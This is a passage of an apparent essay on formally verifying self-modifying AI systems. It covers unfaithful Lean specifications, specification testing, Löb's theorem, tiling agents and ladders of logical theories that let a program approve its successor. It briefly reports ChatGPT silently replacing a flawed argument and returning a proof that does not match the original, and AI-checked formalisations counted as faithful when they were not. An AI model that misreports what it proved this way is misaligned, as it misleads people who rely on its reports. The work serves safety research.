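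This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and someone would eventually notice the failure. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof succeeds. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, 290 of the results came with code, and for about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. In one paper OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

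A mistake can also go unnoticed in the definitions a statement depends on. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project had not found anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The project considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. Safety specifications lack this protection, because leaving out a requirement makes a specification easier to prove.

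Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examine what happens when AI systems translate whole arguments into Lean. In one test they gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof that confirmed the statement but not the original argument.

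Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is proved differently. They accept that the Lean theorem is correct, but argue that it doesn't verify the written proof. This matters for a safety case whenever people rely on the written version. If a reservoir's operators read in a report that the wall can take 2.8 m of inflow in an hour, but the checked lemma covers only 2 m, they may plan around a margin that nobody has proved.

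Another of their examples concerns definitions that nothing satisfies. Lean's operator for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Suppose a designer wants the gate to open within an hour of an alarm and writes "the smallest n such that the gate is open n hours after the alarm is at most 1". If the gate never opens, no n qualifies and the set is empty, so Lean takes the smallest n to be 0 and the specification is satisfied.

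Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can catch every case of this kind. They consider definitions of the form "the smallest n for which this polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers", where the equation has whole-number coefficients and at least nine unknowns besides n. No algorithm can always tell whether such an n exists, even if it could also find out whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem). More elaborate definitions make the task harder without limit. So no translator can give the right answer for every such definition, but a designer with one gate can still demand a separate proof that the gate opens at all.

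Formal statements often fail to match their intended meaning. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a figure from FormalMATH, a collection of formal mathematics problems, whose makers checked the meaning of Lean statements with correct syntax and rejected 60.7% of them.

### Testing a specification before proving anything

A designer can test a specification, like a program, on cases where the right answer is known. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) requires a specification to accept every intended output of a program and reject every unintended one. For the reservoir, the cases would be possible histories of the water, and the people affected would decide which ones to forbid.

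| Case | Wanted | "True level at most 10 m" | "Gauge reads at most 10 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks at 6 m and the water reaches 10.2 m | Forbid | Forbids | Permits |
| The water stands at 9.9 m all summer and covers the campsite | Forbid | Permits | Permits |
| The gate never shuts and the town runs short of water | Forbid | Permits | Permits |
| The water reaches 9.9 m for an hour in winter and the gauge reads 10.1 m | Permit | Permits | Forbids |

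Four cases are enough to expose faults in both formulas before anyone spends time on a proof. The last row is needed because a specification that forbids everything would pass any test made only of bad cases.

Evidence from software suggests that many specifications would fail such tests. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications that language models and older tools had written for Java programs, all of which a verifier had accepted as consistent with the code. Of these, 22.7% placed no requirement on the result, and only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. One specification, for a program that swaps capital and small letters, required only that a small letter produce some capital, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would have satisfied it. It also excluded inputs such as "+", which the program handles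 correctly.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) produces bad cases automatically by making small changes to a correct program, such as swapping "and" with "or", and keeping the inputs on which the altered program gives a different result. This works less well when several results are acceptable, because, as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) notes, the change may turn one valid output into another. For example, a controller that opens the gate at 6.5 m instead of 7 m behaves differently but isn't unsafe.

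Cases reveal only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Another method is to have two teams formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove their formulas equivalent. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) points out that no automatic method can compare an informal text with a formal one, because ordinary language has no formal definition. Two formal statements don't have this problem. If the second team writes the gate requirement as "there is an n, at most 1, such that the gate is open n hours after the alarm", the attempted proof will fail, because a gate that never opens satisfies the first team's version but not the second's.

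*Symbolic Informalization* also describes software that uses fixed rules to turn formal statements back into ordinary mathematical prose, so that people who don't read Lean can compare the result with the original. In the *EconCSLib* workflow (Garg 2026), a language model writes the Lean code, Lean checks the proofs, and people, with a model's help, check that the formal statements match the paper's claims.

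Leaving that last check mainly to AI systems has gone badly at least once. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who went through one of the books and could not find a single accurate target statement, although Meta counted 56% of them as formalised. Two human teams can also overlook the same thing. If nobody has told either team about the campsite, their formulas may well be equivalent, and both will permit the flood.

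## Why a system cannot take its own soundness as an axiom

Even if the specification is exactly right, the successor may fail to win approval, because the old gate program still needs the premise that whatever the new one proves about the water is true. When both programs use the same theory, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the obvious way to supply this premise, which is to prove or assume it within that theory. This holds even when everybody already trusts the theory, which makes the premise look like the easiest of the six to supply.

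### How a theory refers to its own proofs

Let T be a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Logicians assign a number to every statement and every proof in T, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers, which T can express. The most important of these use the provability predicate, written □. For any statement S, □S means "some number encodes a proof of S in T". If S is "the wall holds", then □S is a claim about whether a proof exists, not about the wall.

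The predicate has three properties, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- If T proves S, then T proves □S. A proof is a finite text, and T can verify it step by step.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one more step gives a proof of B.
- T proves □S → □□S. The reasoning behind the first condition is simple enough for T to carry out itself.

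A theory can justify relying on a specific proof that has already been written out. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) uses a fact called explicit reflection: for any particular number m, Peano arithmetic proves "if m encodes a proof of S, then S". If m does encode such a proof, Peano arithmetic proves S, and the conditional follows. If m doesn't, Peano arithmetic can prove this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. Explicit reflection is enough for an old gate program that checks each proof and moves the gate itself.

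Approving a successor requires a stronger statement, because the successor's proofs don't exist yet. The old program needs "if any number encodes a proof of S, then S", which is written □S → S. The reflection principle for T is the assumption that this holds for every statement S.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. So unless T can prove S, it cannot show that a proof of S would be reliable. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem. A theory that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would also prove the hypothesis, whether or not it was true.

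The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, which resembles the trick that lets a program print its own text, gives T a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose that T proves □S → S. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → S). This is the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → S)). T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so by the first condition it proves that this half is provable.
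3. □L → □(□L → S). By the second condition, if L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then S".
4. □L → (□□L → □S). By the second condition again, if L is provable, and "L is provable" is also provable, then S is provable.
5. □L → □□L. This is the third condition: if L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable too.
6. □L → □S. Lines 4 and 5 together show that if L is provable, S is provable.
7. □L → S. By assumption, if S is provable then S, so line 6 gives "if L is provable, then S".
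8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
9. □L. T has just proved L, so by the first condition it proves that L is provable.
10. S. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7 and does not depend on what S means, so if T proved "if it is provable that the wall fails, then the wall fails", the same ten lines would prove that the wall fails.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ stand for a false statement such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥, which in symbols is ¬□⊥. Since "not A" is equivalent to "if A, then ⊥", this is the same as □⊥ → ⊥. If T proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. So if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

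Designers might try adding the reflection principle to T as a set of new axioms. If T is sound, the enlarged theory is also sound, but □ in the new axioms still refers to proofs in the original T. The new axioms therefore state only that T is sound. To state its own soundness, a theory would need axioms about proofs that use those same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such a theory. But by Löb's theorem, the theory would prove every statement in its language, including 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

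The same problem can also arise outside arithmetic, in logics where □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The axioms of these logics often closely resemble the three conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular of these logics have the problem once the agents can reflect on their own reasoning in a certain way, and offers two sets of axioms that avoid it.

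### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to self-modification. Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves the agent's goal. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents much like itself, which approve building others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

The reason to use proof is that risk accumulates when a system is rewritten many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 rewrites is about 63%. Testing leaves some such risk at every rewrite, but with proofs from true axioms, the risk lies mainly in whether the axioms are in fact true. That risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites if they all rely on the same axioms.

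At the reservoir, let Safe(b) mean that action b keeps the true water level at or below 10 m. The old program takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe, and is considering a successor with the same rule and the same theory. By reading the successor's code, the old program can prove:

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b)

To approve the successor, it has to prove:

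for every action b, if the successor takes b, then Safe(b)

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b, which is the reflection principle for T applied to statements about safety. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step for a given action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Since some actions available to the successor are dangerous, a sound theory can't prove the step for all of them. This is called the Löbian obstacle, and it prevents the old program from approving even an exact copy of itself by this route.

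The people who built the old program argued that it would act only on proofs in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that its actions would therefore be safe. The old program can't make the same argument about its successor, because T can't prove that whatever T proves is true.

If the designers add the missing step as an axiom, and □ covers proofs that use the new axiom, then T proves Safe(b) for every action b, including "keep the gate shut throughout the flood". The program's rule of acting only on proofs then no longer excludes any action. Limiting the axiom to statements about the gate doesn't help, because Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately.

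Fallenstein and Soares get the same result for an agent that compares actions. The agent has a default policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component may propose a different action if it proves that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. This design is attractive because a bad proposal without a valid proof does no harm. However, if T includes the reflection principle for itself, T proves that the successor's default policy is the worst possible policy, so any proposal counts as at least as good.

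The procrastination paradox shows informally why this kind of trust is dangerous. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some point, and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the goal is achieved, so waiting is acceptable. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

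An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't assume that its later self's proof would be correct, so it can't complete this argument and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle is partly useful, and that any way around it must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

### Why the old program can't simulate its successor

The old program could avoid trusting the successor's proofs if it could work out every action the successor will take and check each one. If the successor has a fixed threshold, the old program can do this with a little algebra. But if the successor reasons better than the old program, having to work out its every action defeats the purpose of building it. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in the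 Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that authors can't write characters much cleverer than themselves.

People have trusted programs in this abstract way for decades. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, didn't know which moves it would make. As *Vingean reflection* describes, they knew how it searched through possible games, and concluded from this that it would try to win and would be good at it.

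A person with enough paper could in principle have predicted every move Deep Blue made, but only by doing its calculations by hand, far more slowly, and knowing Kasparov's replies in advance. To predict its successor's actions, the old gate program would likewise need next winter's gauge readings, or would have to run its successor on every possible series of readings.

Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Vinge's Principle* gives the corresponding rule for proofs. The successor's inputs, internal states and outputs may appear only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action b that the successor takes". The argument that ran into Löb's theorem had this form. An agent that reasons about its successor's actions one at a time can rely on explicit reflection, but one that must cover them all together needs the general principle.

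### Limiting the length of proofs

Löb's theorem as stated allows proofs of any length, but real computers can't search for proofs of unlimited length. Perhaps a successor that acts only on short proofs would be easier to trust.

For a single fixed limit, T can prove the required principle in theory, because only finitely many texts are short enough and T can establish for each one whether it is a proof of S. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols and a limit of 1,000 characters, there are roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to check. Proofs much shorter than this exhaustive check can exist, but they can't be far shorter than the limit itself, because a version of the ten lines above would again turn such a proof into a proof of S. The old program would also need a new proof whenever a successor raised the limit.

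Critch proved what happens when one argument covers every limit. The length of a proof has to be counted in characters, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. Write □ₙS for "S has a proof of fewer than n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than a certain minimum rate. Critch's theorem is:

if T proves that, for all k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), then there is a number k̂ such that T proves p(k) for all k > k̂

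Let p(k) be the statement that, if the reservoir's water stands at 7.2 m, the gate can stay shut for k hours without any permitted inflow topping the wall. At 2 m an hour, the water reaches 10 m after 1.4 hours, so p(k) is false for every whole number k ≥ 2. Suppose the successor shuts the gate for k hours whenever it finds a proof of p(k) shorter than f(k) characters. If T could prove that such proofs are reliable for every k, it would also prove that the gate can safely stay shut for any period longer than k̂ hours. A length limit that grows with the task therefore gives no protection.

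Critch mainly uses the theorem to show that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players can cooperate or defect, and a player who defects gains 1 point and makes the other lose 2. A program called FairBot looks for a proof, shorter than k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet and k is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate. Each seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both to run out of time and defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists faced this question without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

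The same theorem is harmless for FairBot because FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds the proof, so "if there is a short proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate" is true by design. The theorem is disastrous for the gate because proving a claim about the water does not make it true. If T contains a bad axiom, the successor can find a short proof that the gate may stay shut, and the valley will flood anyway.

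### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Many people who verify software doubt that any of this will cause problems for a real system. No algorithm can decide every interesting question about every program, yet engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, because they write those programs to be easy to analyse. A self-modifying system could do the same. At the reservoir, it could divide the water level into a hundred bands, list every band the water might reach from each one within an hour, and check that no sequence of bands leads over the wall. If a proposed successor is too complicated for this method, the system can reject it and look for a simpler one.

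*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working interpreter, a program that runs other programs, that can change its own rules for running them. Each change needs a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that programs which already worked will still give the same results. The interpreter accepted a change that gives a meaning to applying a number as if it were a function, so that (2 3 4) produces 24, while (+ 1 2) still produces 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof could exist. The test for accepting changes can also be changed, but only if the change passes a similar test one level up.

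Defenders of the research reply that the Löbian obstacle has little to do with undecidability in general. Everybody agrees that a system may reject successors it can't analyse, but the obstacle also forces it to reject a trivially altered copy of itself if its only reason for trusting the copy is that the copy will act on sound proofs. They also argue that a system must rely on this kind of reason when the chain of successors is long. The first program can examine the second, but not the millionth, which will use designs that nobody has thought of yet, so it can only reason that each program in the chain will judge the next one correctly.

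Amin's interpreter doesn't settle this. Its proofs are about how an altered rule will affect existing programs, and the altered interpreter doesn't then act on new proofs of its own. The kernel also stays outside the system as an independent check.

Critics also argue that people predict their own future conduct fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound, so an AI system could too. Defenders answer that these predictions often fail, and that a system that made billions of mostly small changes to itself would need to be far more reliable than human judgement. The 63% figure shows how quickly small risks accumulate if they are independent. But the defenders' answer holds only if nothing short of proof can make the risk per rewrite small enough, or make it shrink as the system improves, and nobody has shown that.

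Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who described the obstacle, accept that their model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. They compare it with describing how a machine with infinite computing power could play perfect chess. That description is a long way from Deep Blue, but somebody who couldn't give it would be confused about chess. When they released the draft online, one commenter asked why this model was more likely to be relevant than treating a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring. The reply was that any precise model allows people to say exactly what it can't do. This is a fair defence of the model as a starting point, but it gives no reason to expect the same difficulty in systems built differently. MIRI also thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, and Demski and colleagues now study agents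 that maximise expected utility instead.

The critics are right about any successor whose safety the old program can prove without relying on the successor's reasoning. Such a successor can do more than apply a simple threshold. It could use a theorem prover for most decisions and still have a fixed rule that opens the gate whenever the gauge reads above 7.8 m. The algebra for the threshold then shows that the wall holds, however badly the theorem prover reasons. But the successor can never store more water than the fixed rule allows, even when it has a correct proof that a dry week is coming, and no later version may remove the rule without a separate proof.

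The defenders are right about a successor that may do anything it proves safe, if it uses the same theory as the old program and the old program has no other grounds for trusting it. This holds even if the successor differs only slightly. Suppose the new program is identical except that it sorts its list of possible proofs faster. If it had to produce exactly the same actions at the same times, the old program could prove the two equivalent, and so prove that the change makes things no worse. But a faster program gets through more proofs before each gauge reading, and sometimes it will move the gate because of a proof the old one would never have reached. The two programs are then not equivalent, and the old program again needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

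## Logical theories that let a system approve its successor

The old program can use the step □Safe(b) → Safe(b) if □ refers to proofs in a theory other than its own, because Löb's theorem only stops a theory from proving this about itself. But the theories can't form a ring in which each proves the next one consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that the first theory could then chain these proofs together and prove its own consistency. Designers therefore have to give successors a series of theories that never returns to its start, or keep one theory and weaken what the old program must prove.

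### The chocolate problem

A toy problem makes the options easier to compare. Every minute, somebody offers a program a piece of chocolate, and the program has to say yes. Silence counts as a no. Sometimes somebody also offers it a successor, as a program text with a supposed proof attached. If the program accepts, the successor takes over and receives all later offers, including offers of further successors. The program must accept only successors that say yes to chocolate.

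A successor is useless if it outputs yes for a while and then hands over to one that outputs no. So let Yes(q) mean that program q and every later version output yes every minute, whatever anyone offers them. The obvious solution is a program, Taster, that outputs yes every minute while it checks any proof it has received, and hands over to q if the proof is a valid proof of Yes(q) in the theory T.

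If T is sound, Taster never makes a mistake. But if T is consistent, it can't prove Yes(Taster). Let Nope be a program that always outputs no. If T proved Yes(Taster), it would also prove that Taster never hands over to Nope, and therefore that T contains no proof of Yes(Nope). An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including Yes(Nope), so T would have proved its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Taster therefore has to reject an exact copy of itself.

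### Counting down a ladder

Start with the set theory ZFC and call it T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "if Tₙ proves S, then S", for every statement S

Let Taster-100 be the version of Taster that uses T₁₀₀. When somebody offers it Taster-99, it can prove that Taster-99 and all its successors say yes. Taster-99 says yes until it hands over, and it hands over to a program q only if T₉₉ has proved Yes(q). By an axiom of T₁₀₀, Yes(q) is then true, so Taster-100 accepts Taster-99. Taster-99 can accept Taster-98 in the same way, and after 100 rewrites the program is Taster-0, which has no lower theory to give a successor. Taster-0 can still accept a successor that it can check directly, such as a program that always says yes and never hands over.

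*Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a parable to explain why such a ladder needs a bottom. A mathematician considers a theorem proved because her advisor proved it. The advisor relied on an earlier advisor in the same way, and so on without end, so infinitely many people have "proved" a theorem that nobody ever worked out. A ladder prevents this because each person has to rely on a weaker theory than the last, until somebody at the bottom has to work out the proof.

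Fallenstein and Soares give an example that starts at T₇, but they don't find this solution particularly satisfactory. The limit on the number of rewrites is less serious than it looks. Assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists is enough to show that every level is consistent, so designers can start as high as they like. With 10²⁷ levels, a system could rewrite itself every nanosecond for longer than the universe has existed.

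The number of levels doesn't have to be fixed beforehand. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) recounts that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied ladders of theories that continue past all the finite levels. A theory that combines all the finite levels proves each of them sound, so a program that starts there can choose any finite level for its first successor. Each later successor then uses a lower level, as before.

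The more serious drawback is that the theory can only get weaker from one program to the next. This hardly matters for the reservoir, because even ZFC, the weakest theory in the sequence, is more than strong enough for the algebra of water levels. But if mathematicians find a good new axiom, no program in the sequence can use this argument to approve a successor that adopts it.

### A descent with no bottom

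If a sequence of theories has no last member, and each Tₙ is defined as Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, the theories are inconsistent. Each definition depends on the next without end, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits. The inconsistency follows from a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, which Łełyk and Walsh cite. It states that no program can list a sequence of consistent theories for which Peano arithmetic proves, for all n at once, that the nth theory proves the next one consistent. Peano arithmetic can prove this about the sequence defined above.

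The same theorem allows sequences in which Peano arithmetic can verify each step separately but not all of them together. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that came out of a workshop in December 2013. Every axiom has an escape clause:

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if text number n is not a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

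For any particular n, Peano arithmetic proves that the text encoded by n is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove in a single statement that the texts for all n fail to be such proofs, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

Consistency alone is enough for the chocolate problem. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved Yes(q), but after some series of offers q said no in the fifth minute. Running q for five minutes would show this, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce the calculation, so Tₙ₊₁ would also prove the negation of Yes(q). Therefore, if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and proves Yes(q), q is a yes-sayer. Tₙ can prove this, so Taster-0 can accept Taster-1, which can accept Taster-2, and so on without end.

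To show that T₀ is consistent, Fallenstein first reasons inside ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let text n be the first proof of 0 = 1. The escape clause then applies at n, so Tₙ adds nothing to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ adds only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds only that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on up to T₀. ZFC can prove all these theories consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

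Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then verify the contradiction and use it to prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. Each later theory is then consistent if the one before it is. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent too. All the theories are also sound, because the one axiom each adds to Peano arithmetic is true.

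Even a contradiction in ZFC would do little harm. Suppose the shortest proof of it had 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols. If we number all possible texts from shortest to longest, the proof's number would be above 10¹⁹⁹⁸. Taster-0 and its successors could make that many rewrites before one of them reached the escape clause and got stuck, so the sequence would be extremely long, though no longer endless.

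Each theory in the sequence lacks at least one theorem of the theory before it, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself. But Fallenstein shows that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, stops falling after finitely many steps.

### Goals that must eventually happen

The five-minute argument works only for goals of the form "this never happens", where a finite calculation can expose any failure. One example is "the water never exceeds 10 m", if a program can calculate from the world model whether the water has exceeded 10 m by any given time. The argument doesn't work for "somebody eventually says yes", because however long nobody has said yes, somebody still might.

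An earlier endless sequence of theories by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which each theory proves the next one sound for every kind of statement, brings back the procrastination paradox. Suppose that only one program has to output yes, at any time, and that a program may hand over to its successor without answering. If every program proves in time that a later one will output yes, they all hand over and none ever outputs it. Fallenstein notes that the theories in this sequence are consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove false statements. The same is true of the theories in a sequence by the logician Albert Visser, which Łełyk and Walsh reconstruct with the same set-theory trick.

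Łełyk and Walsh describe what is possible without this flaw. A program can list an infinite sequence of theories that are all sound for claims of the form "this eventually happens", where each theory proves that the next is sound for such claims. In such a sequence, at least one of the procrastinating programs must fail to find its proof in the time allowed, and so output yes, because otherwise the theories would prove a false claim of this form.

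The limit arises for claims of the form "from some time on, this never happens again", for example that after a period of adjustment the water stays below 9 m forever. Pakhomov and Walsh had proved that no program can list an endless sequence of theories in which each theory is sound about all such claims and proves that its successor is too. Łełyk and Walsh construct such sequences, which therefore cannot be generated by any program.

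### An unknown level of trust

Parametric polymorphism, another method from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, lets every version use the same theory. In a simple form, the theory S has a constant κ, which stands for a whole number that no axiom specifies. S also has this axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0 and S proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

"S proves" here includes proofs that use the new axiom, so S does contain statements about its own proofs. But relying on a proof requires reducing κ by one.

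If the rest of S is sound, its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. For κ = 0, the new axiom is trivially true because its condition fails. Suppose all theorems are true for κ = 5. If S proves φ(κ), then φ(5) is true, which is what the axiom states when κ = 6. So all theorems are true for κ = 6, and by induction they are true for every whole number.

In the chocolate problem, let Yes(0, q) mean that q says yes until it hands over. Let Yes(k + 1, q) mean that q says yes until it hands over, and that Yes(k, r) is true of any program r that it hands over to. The new Taster accepts q if it receives a proof in S of Yes(κ, q). When somebody offers it an exact copy of itself, S can prove Yes(κ, Taster) as follows:

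1. Taster's code shows that it says yes until it hands over. If κ = 0, nothing more is needed.
2. If κ > 0 and Taster hands over to some program q, S has proved Yes(κ, q).
3. By the new axiom, Yes(κ − 1, q) is true.
4. So Taster says yes until it hands over, and whatever it hands over to is good for κ − 1 further handovers. This is Yes(κ, Taster).

Taster accepts the copy. It also accepts a copy that sorts its list of proofs faster, the kind of trivial change that a program with an ordinary theory had to reject. It still rejects Nope, because Yes(κ, Nope) is false for every κ, so S can't prove it.

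Löb's theorem causes no problem here because S can't prove that κ > 0. The most that S can prove about itself is "if κ > 0, then S is consistent". The method's main weakness is that Taster can't prove outright that even its first successor will choose well, because it can't rule out that κ is 0. The designers can tell from outside S that Taster and its successors will say yes forever, because the theorems are true for every value of κ. But their argument uses the soundness of S, which S can't establish, so the system approves its successors on weaker grounds than the ones that persuaded its designers to build it.

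The method also needs a goal that can be split into a number of steps. It suits "say yes through the next κ handovers", but a program that has to ensure an eventual yes can't safely hand over the job when κ might be 0, so it has to say yes itself.

### Reflection in a working proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar built a version of this idea in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can express and prove most ordinary mathematics. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself. The simplest safe arrangement is to require a proof that each new version won't overwrite the file before it is itself replaced, and to check that the code for replacements, including the proof checker, hasn't changed. If updates may also change that code, the system needs the reflection principle in a form that a chain of versions can use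 repeatedly.

The work uses two copies of the logic. The user works in "outer HOL", and "inner HOL" is a formal description of the same logic inside it. Kumar and others had already proved in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every mathematical structure in which its axioms are true. But a statement could mean something different in a model from what it means in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote software that takes a statement, builds a model in which the inner copy of the statement means the same as the original, and proves that it does. The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. For a given statement φ, HOL4 can then prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

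By Gödel's theorem, proving in HOL that HOL has a model requires an extra axiom. This axiom states that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets below this size form a model of set theory, which supplies the model of HOL.

With one inaccessible cardinal, the principle works only once. Outer HOL assumes the cardinal and inner HOL doesn't, so the successor's proofs can't use the principle again. With two cardinals, one larger than the other, the successor may assume one of them and use the principle once more. This is again a ladder, in which each additional cardinal allows one more use.

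To avoid fixing the height, Fallenstein and Kumar treat the number of cardinals as a variable, a technique called model polymorphism. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. They proved:

if inner HOL proves "for all t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v)", then for all t, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v)

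Relying on the successor's proof uses up one cardinal, but the successor also has one fewer update to cover, so the two changes cancel. The old program must prove Safe(t + 1, old), which reduces to proving Safe(t, v) for every v it might install, and it can use C(t + 1) to do so. The successor can use the same theorem for its own updates.

At the top of the chain, somebody still has to assume C(t + 1) for every t. It would be more than enough to assume that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists often make this assumption, but ZFC can't prove it. In a safety argument, it only has to guarantee that the proofs don't lead to false conclusions about programs. A reservoir's owner has much more reason to worry about the 2 m limit on inflow than about this assumption.

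The software proves reflection principles. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build a self-replacing system that uses them, and left that for future work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, identifies toy agents inside HOL as the next step. It also reports that the project revealed difficulties that earlier theory hadn't. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object.

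### Assertible instead of true

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also keeps a single theory but changes what it claims about its proofs. Weaver adds a predicate that means "assertible": a statement is assertible if somebody could give a perfect justification for it. Write Assert(S) for "S is assertible". The main axioms are:

- S → Assert(S), for every statement S.
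- Assert(A and B) is equivalent to Assert(A) and Assert(B), and similarly for "or" and "for every number".
- If "A implies B" is assertible, then Assert(A) implies Assert(B).
- Every axiom on a list that includes all those above is assertible.

The logic omits the converse of the first axiom, Assert(S) → S. That converse would guarantee that all justifications are sound, including any that relied on it. The logic also omits the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

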